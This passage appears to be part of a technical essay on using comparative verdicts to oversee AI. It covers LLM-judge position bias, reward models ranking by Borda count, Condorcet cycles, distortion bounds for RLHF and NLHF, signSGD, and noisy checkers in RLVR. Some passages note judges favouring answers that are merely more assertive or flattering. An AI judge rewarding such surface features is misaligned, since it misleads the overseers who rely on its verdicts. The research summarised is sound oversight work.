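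On average, it took 11 votes for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from all 50. For the easier tasks 3 votes were enough, but for the harder ones even 50 were not. Some of the flips may not be random, since Yagubyan also varied the order of the answers. The 50-vote verdict could also be wrong.

### Why the results differ

Much of the conflict comes from whether one answer was really better than the other. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers, which averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Tripathi and colleagues included pairs in which both answers followed every instruction, so the correct verdict was a tie. Judges gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of these pairs, but when asked to compare the answers, they called a tie in only 2% to 7% and mostly picked a winner on irrelevant grounds.

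In other data, options tie even though one is better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs of answers. When GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs tied, but only 3.9% tied when it compared the answers directly. One answer was better in 3,662 of the pairs with tied scores, and direct comparison picked it in 78.5% of these. So direct comparison can detect a difference too small to change the scores, but it can also pick a winner when there is no difference.

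Letting judges call a tie doesn't solve this problem. Tripathi and colleagues, Yagubyan and the GPT-5 study all allowed ties, but their judges seldom called one. Whitehouse and colleagues had the judge score both answers side by side, which may work better because the judge can express a tie by giving equal scores.

A *rubric*, a written description of what each score means, makes scores more reliable when judges score each answer separately. Whitehouse and colleagues found that rubrics raised judges' agreement with people by 2.5 percentage points on average when the judges saw one answer, but by only about 1 point when they saw two. The second answer seems to partly replace the rubric by giving the judge something to compare the first with.

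*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows how unreliable scores can be with a generic rubric. Four judges evaluated 12 AI systems, first with scores from 0 to 5 and then by comparing each system's answers with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini. The variance of the judges' disagreements about particular systems was about equal to the variance between systems when they gave scores, but roughly a hundredth of it when they made comparisons. But the order of the answers affected the comparisons, and using only one order would have introduced a bias 1.23 times as large as the median effect the study was designed to detect.

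Flip rates can also make judges look worse than they are. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, point out that the Bradley-Terry model predicts frequent flips between close options, where a wrong verdict does little damage to a ranking. They had six small models compare 200 school texts by difficulty and 200 student essays by quality, showing each pair in both orders. Gemma-3-4B gave the same verdict in both orders for only 22% of pairs of school texts, while GPT-5.4-nano did so for 78%. Yet their rankings of the texts were almost equally close to the teachers' ranking, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69.

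Across the models and the two sets of texts, consistency on the quarter of pairs that people ranked furthest apart correlated at 0.90 with the accuracy of the final ranking. For the closest quarter, the correlation was only 0.25. These figures rest on just 12 data points, but they fit the earlier calculation that the loss from a wrong sign equals the size of the effect. They are less reassuring for someone choosing between two options that are close.

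### Newer judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including several models released in early 2026. The table shows five of them. The first column of results covers questions with one objectively correct answer, and the second covers human preferences, excluding ties. Position bias is how far the win rate of answers in one position was from 50%.

| Judge | Picks the correct answer | Agrees with human preferences | Position bias, in percentage points |
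|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 65% | 81% | 19.2 |
| GPT-4o | 67% | 83% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81% | 84% | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 96% | 85% | 0.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96% | 85% | 3.8 |

The newer judges were much better at recognizing correct answers, but hardly better at predicting preferences. People agreed with each other only 81% of the time on the same benchmark, according to a figure Yagubyan cites, so there may be little room for improvement on preferences. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning to make the tests comparable, so the judges may do better in normal use.

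A judge can be extremely consistent and still unreliable. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability in the study, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and also the largest position bias. Repeating its comparisons with the options in the same order would only make an overseer more confident in a biased verdict.

Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and its chance of winning, which is encouraging. But unlike Tripathi and colleagues, they didn't rewrite answers to sound more assertive or flattering, so their results don't show whether such rewrites would affect newer judges' choices.

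### A procedure for getting a verdict

These results suggest a procedure for using an AI judge to decide whether an action helps:

1. Compare the action with the baseline action in both orders. If the verdict changes with the order, count it as a tie.
2. Allow ties, and also ask for a score for each option against a written rubric. If the scores are equal but the judge still picks a winner, check whether the winner is merely more confident or more elaborate.
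3. Repeat the comparison. A few votes are enough when the verdicts agree. If they are still close to evenly split after ten or twenty, it is usually better to report that the direction is not yet known than to keep voting.
4. Report the split as well as the winner.

*Before the Action* (2026) tests how well AI models come up with hypotheses. Its judge sees each pair in both orders and chooses among five verdicts, from "significantly better" through a tie to "significantly worse". The results then go into a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for ties.

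Developers often set a judge's *temperature*, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero. In Yagubyan's experiment, this cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8%. But the verdicts may be no more accurate, and they no longer show how close the decision was. A judge that gives A a 51% probability can answer "A" every time, just like one that gives it 99%.

Using several different judges helps with errors that one judge would repeat. Yagubyan's two judges reached the same majority verdict on only 76% of tasks. *Who can we trust?* (2026) adds a reliability parameter for each judge to the Bradley-Terry model and estimates it from the judges' comparisons alone. This can reduce the weight of an erratic judge. But judges that share a bias will agree with one another and may look reliable, so detecting the bias requires cases with known answers.

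Anyone reporting the split should also say where the votes came from. Seven votes out of ten from repeated runs of one model suggest that the model rates the options as close. Seven out of ten from different people may also mean that the options are close, or that the action is clearly good for seven of them and clearly bad for the other three.

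## Combining verdicts across cases and people

If an action helps 51 people by 1 unit each and harms 49 others by 10 units each, a majority will correctly say that it helps them, but the total effect is 51 − 490 = −439. Polling more people wouldn't reveal the loss, because nobody has made a mistake.

Whether the majority verdict matches the sign of the total effect depends on how large the losses are compared with the gains. If a share p of people gain and the rest lose, the total is positive when the average loss is less than p/(1 − p) times the average gain. That limit is 1.04 for a 51% majority, 9 for a 90% majority and 99 for a 99% majority. A large majority is therefore decent evidence about the total unless the action could do some people enormous harm, but a narrow majority is almost no evidence.

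### Why comparisons can't settle trade-offs

The same problem arises when one person judges many cases. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons of answers can always choose the model a developer prefers.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Model 1 answers the first prompt better, and Model 2 answers the second better. A developer who cares more about the first prompt prefers Model 1 overall, and one who cares more about the second prefers Model 2. Both developers give the same verdict on every pair of answers, so the algorithm gets the same data from each and chooses the same model. That choice is wrong for one of them, however many comparisons the developers provide.

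In the earlier example of a corrected medical error against two improvements in style, the correction outweighs the improvements because 100 is more than 0.2 + 0.2. If the error were trivial and correcting it were worth only 0.3, the other model would be better, but the three verdicts would not change.

The theorem doesn't show how often an algorithm will choose wrongly, and it covers only comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Comparing the two models directly would correctly show which is better, but Whitfill and Slocum think a labeler might need weeks to decide between two chatbots. Another option is to have people compare gambles. Someone who is indifferent between a certain improvement in style and a 1-in-500 chance of correcting the medical error values the correction 500 times as much as the improvement. People only have to rank the options, but their answers reveal how much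 more they value one outcome than another, provided that they can judge small probabilities sensibly.

The Bradley-Terry model doesn't solve this problem because people may be almost unanimous about small and large improvements alike, as with the gains of $10 and $1,000. Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, which is too few to estimate how often people would disagree about it.

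Ordinary training makes trade-offs of this kind. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a model with DPO and tracked its loss on 100 held-out examples, the average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples rose.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum address this problem by asking labelers directly how much better one answer is than another. Labelers pick the better of two answers and enter the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. One labeler entered 6.34 for an explanation of data structures when the other answer was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". A slightly more formal and informative explanation of the term "nuclear family" received a value of 0.13.

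Five labelers made more than 25,000 of these judgments, and reported that each took roughly 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. Whitfill and Slocum then adapted DPO to fit the amounts, and compared it with the ordinary version:

| Test | Comparisons only | With amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the model that the labeler prefers | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Ranks the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
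| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for differences that are mainly style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge | 56.7% | 56.4% |

The first row comes from an experiment in which two models differed on only three prompts, so labelers could easily say which model they preferred. The methods disagreed in 48 of 401 cases, which suggests signs alone were usually enough. The other rows come from training a language model with 7 billion parameters. Using amounts hardly changed how often the model ranked answers correctly. As intended, it did better on the pairs labelers cared about most and worse on style. The gain on Arena-Hard is large in relative terms but is only 2.1 points, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margin of error for it.

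They also tested how well each method predicted amounts it had not seen. The method trained on amounts had an average squared error about 56% lower than the other. So the amounts contain real information, but this comparison probably exaggerates how much, because only that method had been trained to predict them.

The amounts are noisy. On a small set of shared examples, the labelers agreed with one another only about 67% of the time. The results in the table suggest that the amounts are still useful, but five labelers are too few to show how well the method would work with a broader group.

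Labelers also only said what they would pay and never paid it. Whitfill and Slocum cite research from other settings in which stated and real payments were not very different. Even if people overstate every amount by half, the choice of model stays the same, because multiplying all the amounts by 1.5 doesn't change which total is larger. Uneven overstatement does cause errors, for example if labelers greatly exaggerate what they would pay for safety but are accurate about style.

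Differences in wealth are harder to deal with. A rich person may offer $50 for an improvement that matters less to them than a $5 improvement matters to a poor person. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by their standard deviation, which puts everyone on a similar scale. But this also removes real differences in how much people care, so someone whose health depends on the answers counts the same as someone asking out of idle curiosity. That loss matters less for their purpose, satisfying one developer, than it would for adding up benefits to many users. They also assume that $10 is worth exactly ten times as much as $1, which is doubtful for amounts large enough to strain a budget.

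Grades such as "slightly better" and "much better" don't involve money. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on such grades and learns from the data how large a difference in score each grade represents. The models predicted the strength of a preference to within one grade about 85% of the time. But the learned differences are on the reward model's own scale, so they don't show how many small improvements are worth one large one.

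### What reward models do with disagreement

RLHF usually combines comparisons from many people without telling the reward model who made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a verdict but is missing from the reward model's input. They imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This is slightly more convenient for most users but could leave poorer ones unaware of how to pay for college.

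Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, reward models trained in the standard way rank options by their *Borda count*. An option's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another option from the set. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. When the Bradley-Terry model fits the data as well as possible, each option's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. A higher score means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the options in the same order as their actual win rates.

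Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and two others rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Win rates against the other answers | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% |

The reward model will score B highest, even though most raters prefer A to either alternative. That may be a good result, since no rater ranks B last. According to Halpern and colleagues, the Borda count favors broadly acceptable answers over ones with narrower but stronger support, and critics complain that this rewards blandness.

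However, B beats A only because of C, which nobody ranks first. Without C, A would win by 60% to 40%. Adding a near-copy of C would raise B's Borda count to about 80% and leave A's at 60%. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many versions of the same answer, so the winner can depend on how many versions are in the data. Many developers also replace split votes with the majority verdict before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many other answers they beat by majority vote, and the training data no longer show whether a vote was close.

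Raters can also disagree because they were asked different questions. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which half the comparisons were about which response was more helpful and half about which was less harmful. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response. A model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful response higher 52% of the time. One trained on the harmlessness data did so only 4% of the time, but was no better than chance at identifying the more helpful response. Training on both gave a rate of 25%. They then trained a model to estimate a range of possible scores for each response, and compared responses by the bottom of the range. This reduced the rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

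*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows that comparisons can recover the order of options' average values if people's values for each option are spread symmetrically around the average, because the majority then always prefers the option with the higher average. Standard RLHF can still get the order wrong, because its fitting method gives less weight to people with strong, consistent preferences. The paper's method instead chooses scores that agree with as many individual verdicts as possible. In simulations that used AI models of real people and didn't assume symmetry, this reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. But it wouldn't help in the opening example, where the majority favors the action although the total effect is negative.

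### Majority cycles

Majority verdicts may not even produce a consistent order. In the following example, the numbers show how much each person values each option.

| Person | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Cara | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 5 | 5 |

Ann and Cara prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cara prefer C to A. A committee that always switches to whatever the majority prefers will go from A to C to B and back to A, although A has by far the highest total. This is called a *Condorcet cycle*, and it resembles the cycle among tuberculosis treatments, with people in place of possible outcomes for one patient.

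A reward model can't represent a cycle, since it gives each option a single number. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences if and only if they contain no cycle. It also proves that, if at least three people rank the responses at random under a fairly general model, the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows. But one cycle among hundreds of mediocre responses does little harm if everyone agrees on the best one, and real rankings may be much less random than the proof assumes.

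*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) deals with cycles by not assigning scores. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average in direct comparisons. In the example, it would choose each option a third of the time. This treats the options equally but produces an average total of 7.3, compared with 12 for always choosing A.

### How much welfare comparisons can lose

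Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006), in *The Distortion of Cardinal Preferences in Voting*, introduced a measure of how badly a voting rule can do because it uses only rankings. A rule's *distortion* is the largest possible value of

total welfare from the best option / total welfare from the chosen option,

where welfare is the sum of everyone's values. A distortion of 1 would mean that the rule always finds the best option.

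The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a vote that splits evenly between two options. The voters who prefer A value both options at about 1/2, while those who prefer B value B at 1 and A at 0. The average value is then about 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B. The rankings alone give no reason to choose B, so a rule that uses only rankings might choose A, which has about a third of B's average value.

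The loss can be much greater with more options. If each voter's values add up to 1, choosing the option with the most first-place votes has a distortion that grows with the square of the number of options. With ten options, the winner can be about 20 times worse than the best one. Distortion grows at least this fast under any rule that picks a winner from rankings without using chance, and under the Borda rule it can be arbitrarily large. Choosing partly at random reduces the growth to roughly the square root of the number of options.

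These figures are worst cases that allow almost any pattern of values. If people and options are instead points in a space, and each person's loss is their distance from the chosen option, some rules always pick an option whose total loss is at most three times that of the best option, however many options there are. One person's loss then can't be wildly out of proportion to everyone else's, which was the problem in the opening example.

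*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applies the idea to language models. Each person gives every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers according to their own Bradley-Terry model. The parameter β measures how reliably people choose the answer they value more. The table gives the distortion for large β with unlimited comparisons, one from each person.

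| Method | Free to give any answer | Must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about β, at most a multiple of β² | Can grow exponentially with β |
| NLHF | About β/2 | About β/2 |
| Best possible | About β/2 | About β/2 |

The distortion of NLHF is exactly (β/2)(1 + e⁻ᵝ)/(1 − e⁻ᵝ). If people choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99% of comparisons, β is about 4.6 and the distortion is 2.34. The worst case gets worse as judges become more reliable, because their random mistakes are the only evidence of how close two options are in value.

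No method can do better. Suppose, for example, that 19% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. With β at 4.6, the minority choose A over another answer 99% of the time and the majority do so 39% of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons. Comparisons between any two other answers also split evenly, so nothing in the data distinguishes A from the rest, even though its average value is 0.19 and theirs is 0.08.

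RLHF does worse because it must summarize all the comparisons in one score per answer. Gölz and colleagues describe a case in which nearly all comparisons involve an answer C that the original model almost never gives. Suppose that 96.5% of people value A at 0.22, B at 0 and C at 1, while 3.5% value only B, at 1. Both A and B usually lose to C, but B loses slightly less often because its few supporters feel strongly. The reward model therefore scores B above A. If training must keep the model close to the original, the model can't move to C, so it moves to B. Yet people value A six times as much as B on average, and A would beat B in 71% of direct comparisons.

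This case depends on a mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the model is likely to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the two match.

A developer who knows something about each user can also avoid giving everyone the same answer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the NLHF bound to many overlapping groups at once. If almost everyone in a group has the same favorite answer, and the model is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. The paper tests its method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and separate ratings to measure welfare. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF.

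### The case for ordinal feedback

The total of −439 in the opening example depends on the assumption that one person's unit of gain is worth the same as another's, which nobody can check by observation. An overseer can collect ordinal verdicts without comparing different people's feelings, and doesn't need that comparison at all if an action helps everyone. When people disagree, though, counting votes amounts to treating every gain and loss as equally important. This is also a judgment about sizes, and it is often less plausible than a rough estimate.

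Ordinal feedback has a stronger advantage when people have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a voter values two options at 7 and 5 on a scale from 0 to 10. Reporting 10 and 0 instead multiplies their influence on the difference between the totals by five. If everyone did this, the scores would show little more than which option each voter prefers, and anyone who reported honestly would have less influence than the rest. In a majority vote between two options, a voter can lie only by voting for the option they like less.

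With three or more options, people can manipulate ordinal feedback as well. In the Borda example, the three raters who prefer A could falsely claim to prefer C to B. B's count would fall from 70% to 40%, and A would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters could influence reward models this way.

Some rules give people no reason to misreport their views, but they can fall far short of the best possible welfare, which adding up honest scores would achieve. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) describes one such rule that uses rankings and some randomness. With m options, it guarantees at least a constant times m^(−3/4) of the best possible welfare, so having 16 times as many options cuts the guarantee by a factor of eight.

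How much exaggeration matters depends on who gives the feedback. Whitfill and Slocum paid their labelers by the hour, with bonuses for agreeing with one another, so the labelers had little reason to inflate particular amounts. Users who know that their ratings will change a product they rely on have much more reason to exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that, even when nobody is being strategic, giving full weight to strong preferences could let the people with the most extreme views decide what a model does.

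## Training and searching on verdicts of better and worse

An overseer might also withhold the sizes of benefits and harms to restrain the AI system that acts on the verdicts. A system given only verdicts about which of two options is better gets no information about how much it could gain by going further, so it may seem less likely to push an objective to an extreme. Whether this works depends on how much information about size an optimizer (any procedure that searches for better options) needs.

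### Searching with comparisons alone

Suppose an audiologist is setting the volume of a hearing aid on a dial from 0 to 100. The wearer can say which of two settings is better, but not by how much. Quality rises up to some best setting and falls after it. The audiologist starts with an interval that contains the best setting, and has the wearer compare its midpoint with the points a quarter and three quarters of the way along. If the midpoint is better than both, the best setting lies between those two points. If one of them is better than the midpoint, the best setting lies in the half containing that point. Two comparisons are therefore enough to halve the interval.

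Here is the search when the best setting is 62 and the wearer always prefers the closer of two settings:

| Round | Verdicts | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 beats 25, 50 beats 75 | 25 to 75 |
| 2 | 50 beats 37.5, 62.5 beats 50 | 50 to 75 |
| 3 | 62.5 beats 56.25, 62.5 beats 68.75 | 56.25 to 68.75 |

After 20 comparisons the interval is about 0.1 wide, and after 40 it is about 0.0001 wide. Exact scores could make the search faster. For example, if quality followed a parabola, three scores would locate the peak. But the search would end in the same place, because squaring every positive score or taking its logarithm changes neither the comparisons nor the best setting.

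Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, extend this kind of search to many dials and an unreliable judge. Their algorithm picks a dial at random, searches along it, and repeats each comparison until it is clear which setting is better. If two settings are almost equally good, this could take a very long time, so the algorithm also tries other settings nearby. They assume that the objective is smooth and curves by at least some minimum amount, so among any three equally spaced settings, at least one pair differs enough to compare.

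With n dials, T comparisons and a judge who follows Thurstone's model, the result falls short of the best option by at most about n√(n/T), ignoring constants and slowly growing terms. No method that uses noisy scores can guarantee a shortfall below about √(n/T). With either kind of feedback, halving the shortfall takes four times as many queries. Comparisons might still be worse by a factor of up to n, and Jamieson and colleagues leave open whether they are. Noisy measurements of the objective's slope would help much more than scores, since the shortfall then shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

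These guarantees don't carry over to training a language model, which has billions of parameters and no single bowl-shaped objective. They do show that withholding sizes doesn't in itself limit how far a search goes. If the wearer prefers comfortable settings that make speech hard to follow, the audiologist will find the most comfortable one just as precisely. Limiting the *number* of verdicts does restrain the search, since the interval is still 12.5 wide after the six comparisons in the table.

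### Keeping only the signs of a gradient

Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to lower a loss, which is a number for how badly the network does. The gradient g lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates g from a random batch of examples and replaces the parameters x with x − γg, where γ sets the size of the step. Bernstein, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD*, analyze a version that uses only the signs:

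x ← x − γ sign(g).

When training uses only the sign of the gradient, every parameter moves by the same distance γ, up or down. Computers that share the work of training can then send less data, one bit per parameter instead of 32, and settle each sign by majority vote. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, a variant that averages recent gradients before taking the sign matched Adam, a standard optimizer, in accuracy and speed. The two methods are similar because Adam divides a running average of the gradient by the gradient's recent typical size, which would leave only the sign if there were no averaging.

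Safaryan and Richtárik (2019), in *Stochastic Sign Descent Methods*, prove that signSGD works on smooth losses if each sign is right more than half the time. Let ρᵢ be the probability that the sign for parameter i is right. A small step lowers the loss by γ|gᵢ| when that sign is right and raises it by the same amount when it is wrong. The expected reduction is therefore

γ Σ (2ρᵢ − 1)|gᵢ|,

which is positive if every ρᵢ is above 1/2. The estimated sizes can be badly wrong without affecting this. A sign that is right 60% of the time produces a fifth as much progress as one that is always right, but a majority vote among 101 independent computers would raise 60% to 98%. As with other small effects, wrong signs are most common where they cost least.

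*Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) gives an example where the sign of the gradient estimate is usually wrong. The loss is x/4 for x between −1 and 1, so the best value of x is −1 and the true gradient is 1/4. The estimate from a random example is 4 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4, so its average is also 1/4. SGD therefore drifts toward −1. But signSGD moves the wrong way three times out of four, always by the same distance, so it drifts toward 1, the worst point. As with the action that usually gains 1 but occasionally loses 1,000, the most common sign is the opposite of the average's sign. Averaging three estimates before taking the sign would give the right sign 58% of the time.

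Correct signs may not be enough either. Another of their examples, with one constant set to 0.4, has the loss

0.4|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|,

which is zero only when both parameters are zero. At x₁ = 1.5 and x₂ = 0.5, the gradient is (1.4, −0.6). SGD would lower x₁ by more than twice as much as it raised x₂, so their sum would fall. But signSGD changes both by the same amount, and the sum stays at 2. Later steps do the same or the reverse, so the loss never falls below 0.8 whatever the step sizes. Safaryan and Richtárik's guarantee doesn't apply because this loss has a kink where x₁ = x₂. Karimireddy and colleagues also give a smooth version in which signSGD gets stuck when it uses one random example at a time, and Safaryan and Richtárik show that the signs there are right at most half the time.

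The repair, called *error feedback*, is to remember what each step left out. The method adds the leftover from earlier steps to the step that SGD would take. It then moves every parameter by the average size of the result, in the direction of its sign, and saves the difference for next time. In the example, with γ = 0.1:

| Step | SGD step plus leftover | Amount subtracted from x₁, x₂ | New leftover |
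|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14, −0.06 | 0.10, −0.10 | 0.04, 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.18, −0.02 | 0.10, −0.10 | 0.08, 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.22, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.12 | 0.10, −0.10 |

By the third step the leftovers are large enough to change the sign for x₂, so both parameters fall. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that, on smooth losses, error feedback eventually makes progress at the same rate as SGD. But it works by keeping the sizes and using them later, which an overseer who knows only the signs cannot do.

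### When the checker makes mistakes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) also trains models without measuring how good each answer is, since a checker only passes or fails it. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analyze what happens when the checker makes random mistakes in *Rate or Fate?*.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common training method that samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards. Training then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

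Suppose the checker passes a fraction TPR of right answers (the true-positive rate) and a fraction FPR of wrong ones (the false-positive rate). These fractions are also the average rewards of right and wrong answers. Subtracting the group average doesn't change the gap between them, so after the division right answers are ahead by J/σ, where

J = TPR − FPR = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate).

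Let p be the probability that the model answers wrongly, and write it as p = S(z), using the S-shaped curve from the Bradley-Terry model. A wrong answer turns up with probability p and moves z by 1 − p times its result. A right answer turns up with probability 1 − p and moves z by −p times its result. On average, z therefore changes in proportion to −p(1 − p)J/σ. Since p changes p(1 − p) times as fast as z,

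dp/dt = −η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1. So the model improves if J is positive, gets worse if J is negative, and drifts if J is zero.

A checker with 30% false positives and 40% false negatives passes 60% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. The difference, J, is 0.3, so training helps despite the checker's many mistakes. With 60% false positives and 50% false negatives, J is −0.1, and training does harm because wrong answers pass more often than right ones. If both error rates are equal and a verdict is right with probability ρ, then J = 2ρ − 1, the same factor as in signSGD.

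A checker's overall accuracy is a poor guide to J. If 95% of a model's answers to a hard question are wrong, a checker that rejects everything is 95% accurate, but J is zero and the model learns nothing.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python programming problems. They ran software tests on each answer and flipped some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 other problems on the first try. The table shows averages over five runs.

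| False positives | False negatives | J | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |

The direction of learning matches the sign of J in every row. The speed depends on σ as well as J. If 13% of answers are right, σ is 0.19 for the checker whose only mistakes are false negatives and 0.44 for the one whose only mistakes are false positives. The formula predicts that the model learns more than twice as fast from the first checker, which fits that checker's better result in the table. The collapse at J = −0.1 is more severe than the formula suggests. Rad and colleagues think the model may have written longer answers as it got worse, and answers over the length limit automatically failed, which would have lowered J further.

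In the theory, random mistakes slow learning but don't change its final result, as long as J is positive. The experiment can't confirm this because it stopped after two passes through the data, when the runs with J = 0.3 had achieved at most 40% of the gain produced by a perfect checker. Many developers also penalize a model for moving away from its original behavior. Training then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and that point depends on J, so random mistakes can lower the final accuracy as well as slow learning.

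Models also differ in how much noise they tolerate. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of its rewards were wrong, although J was still positive, at 0.4. They also found that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so the evidence for the sign rule is narrow.

### The dispute over wrong rewards

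A widely discussed result seems to contradict the theory. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, half the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

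The wrong answers used as labels were the model's most common answers to the training problems, keeping only the problems where that answer was wrong. A checker that uses these labels should never pass a right answer, so J is negative. For random rewards, J is zero. According to the theory, the model should have become worse when trained on the wrong answers and stayed about the same when trained on random rewards.

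Shao and colleagues point to the model's existing tendency to write Python code while reasoning, although it couldn't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% when they didn't. Training on wrong or random rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. At those accuracies, raising the share from 65% to 100% would add only about 11.5 percentage points to overall accuracy, so writing code more often can explain at most about half of the gains unless the answers also improved in other ways. The same rewards usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse.

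In a later version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how much each update can change the model. They argue that clipping tends to reinforce whatever the model already does often, even when the rewards contain no information. Rad and colleagues' formula omits clipping because it has almost no effect when updates are very small.

Other researchers suspect that the model had seen the test. According to figures that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from the first 60% of its text 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment with random and inverted rewards and found that only correct rewards gave stable gains on fresh problems. Shao and colleagues' own results are consistent with this, since the flawed rewards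 changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points on a 2025 competition held after the model's training data ended.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that gains from this kind of training should at least exceed those from giving the untrained model a better prompt.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked a sample of 20 supposedly wrong labels and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the software hadn't recognized the same answer in a different form. They used GPT-5 Pro, further automatic checks and manual inspection to remove 16.4% of the labels, leaving 12,769 problems. A model trained on the remaining labels scored 9 points lower on MATH-500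 than one trained on correct labels, and 8.5 to 10 points lower on competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for using the right format.

This weakens the claim that wrong labels teach almost as well as right ones, but it doesn't explain the gain from random rewards, which used no labels. Wrong labels can still help, since learning the format can raise a score considerably. But when Zhu and Kang allowed several attempts at each problem, the model trained on wrong labels scored up to 6.1 points below the untrained model.

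### Random mistakes and wrong answer keys

The theory assumes that the checker's chance of making a mistake depends only on whether the answer is right. If the checker reverses 20% of its verdicts at random, for example, J is 0.6 for every question, and sampling more answers makes it clearer which ones are right.

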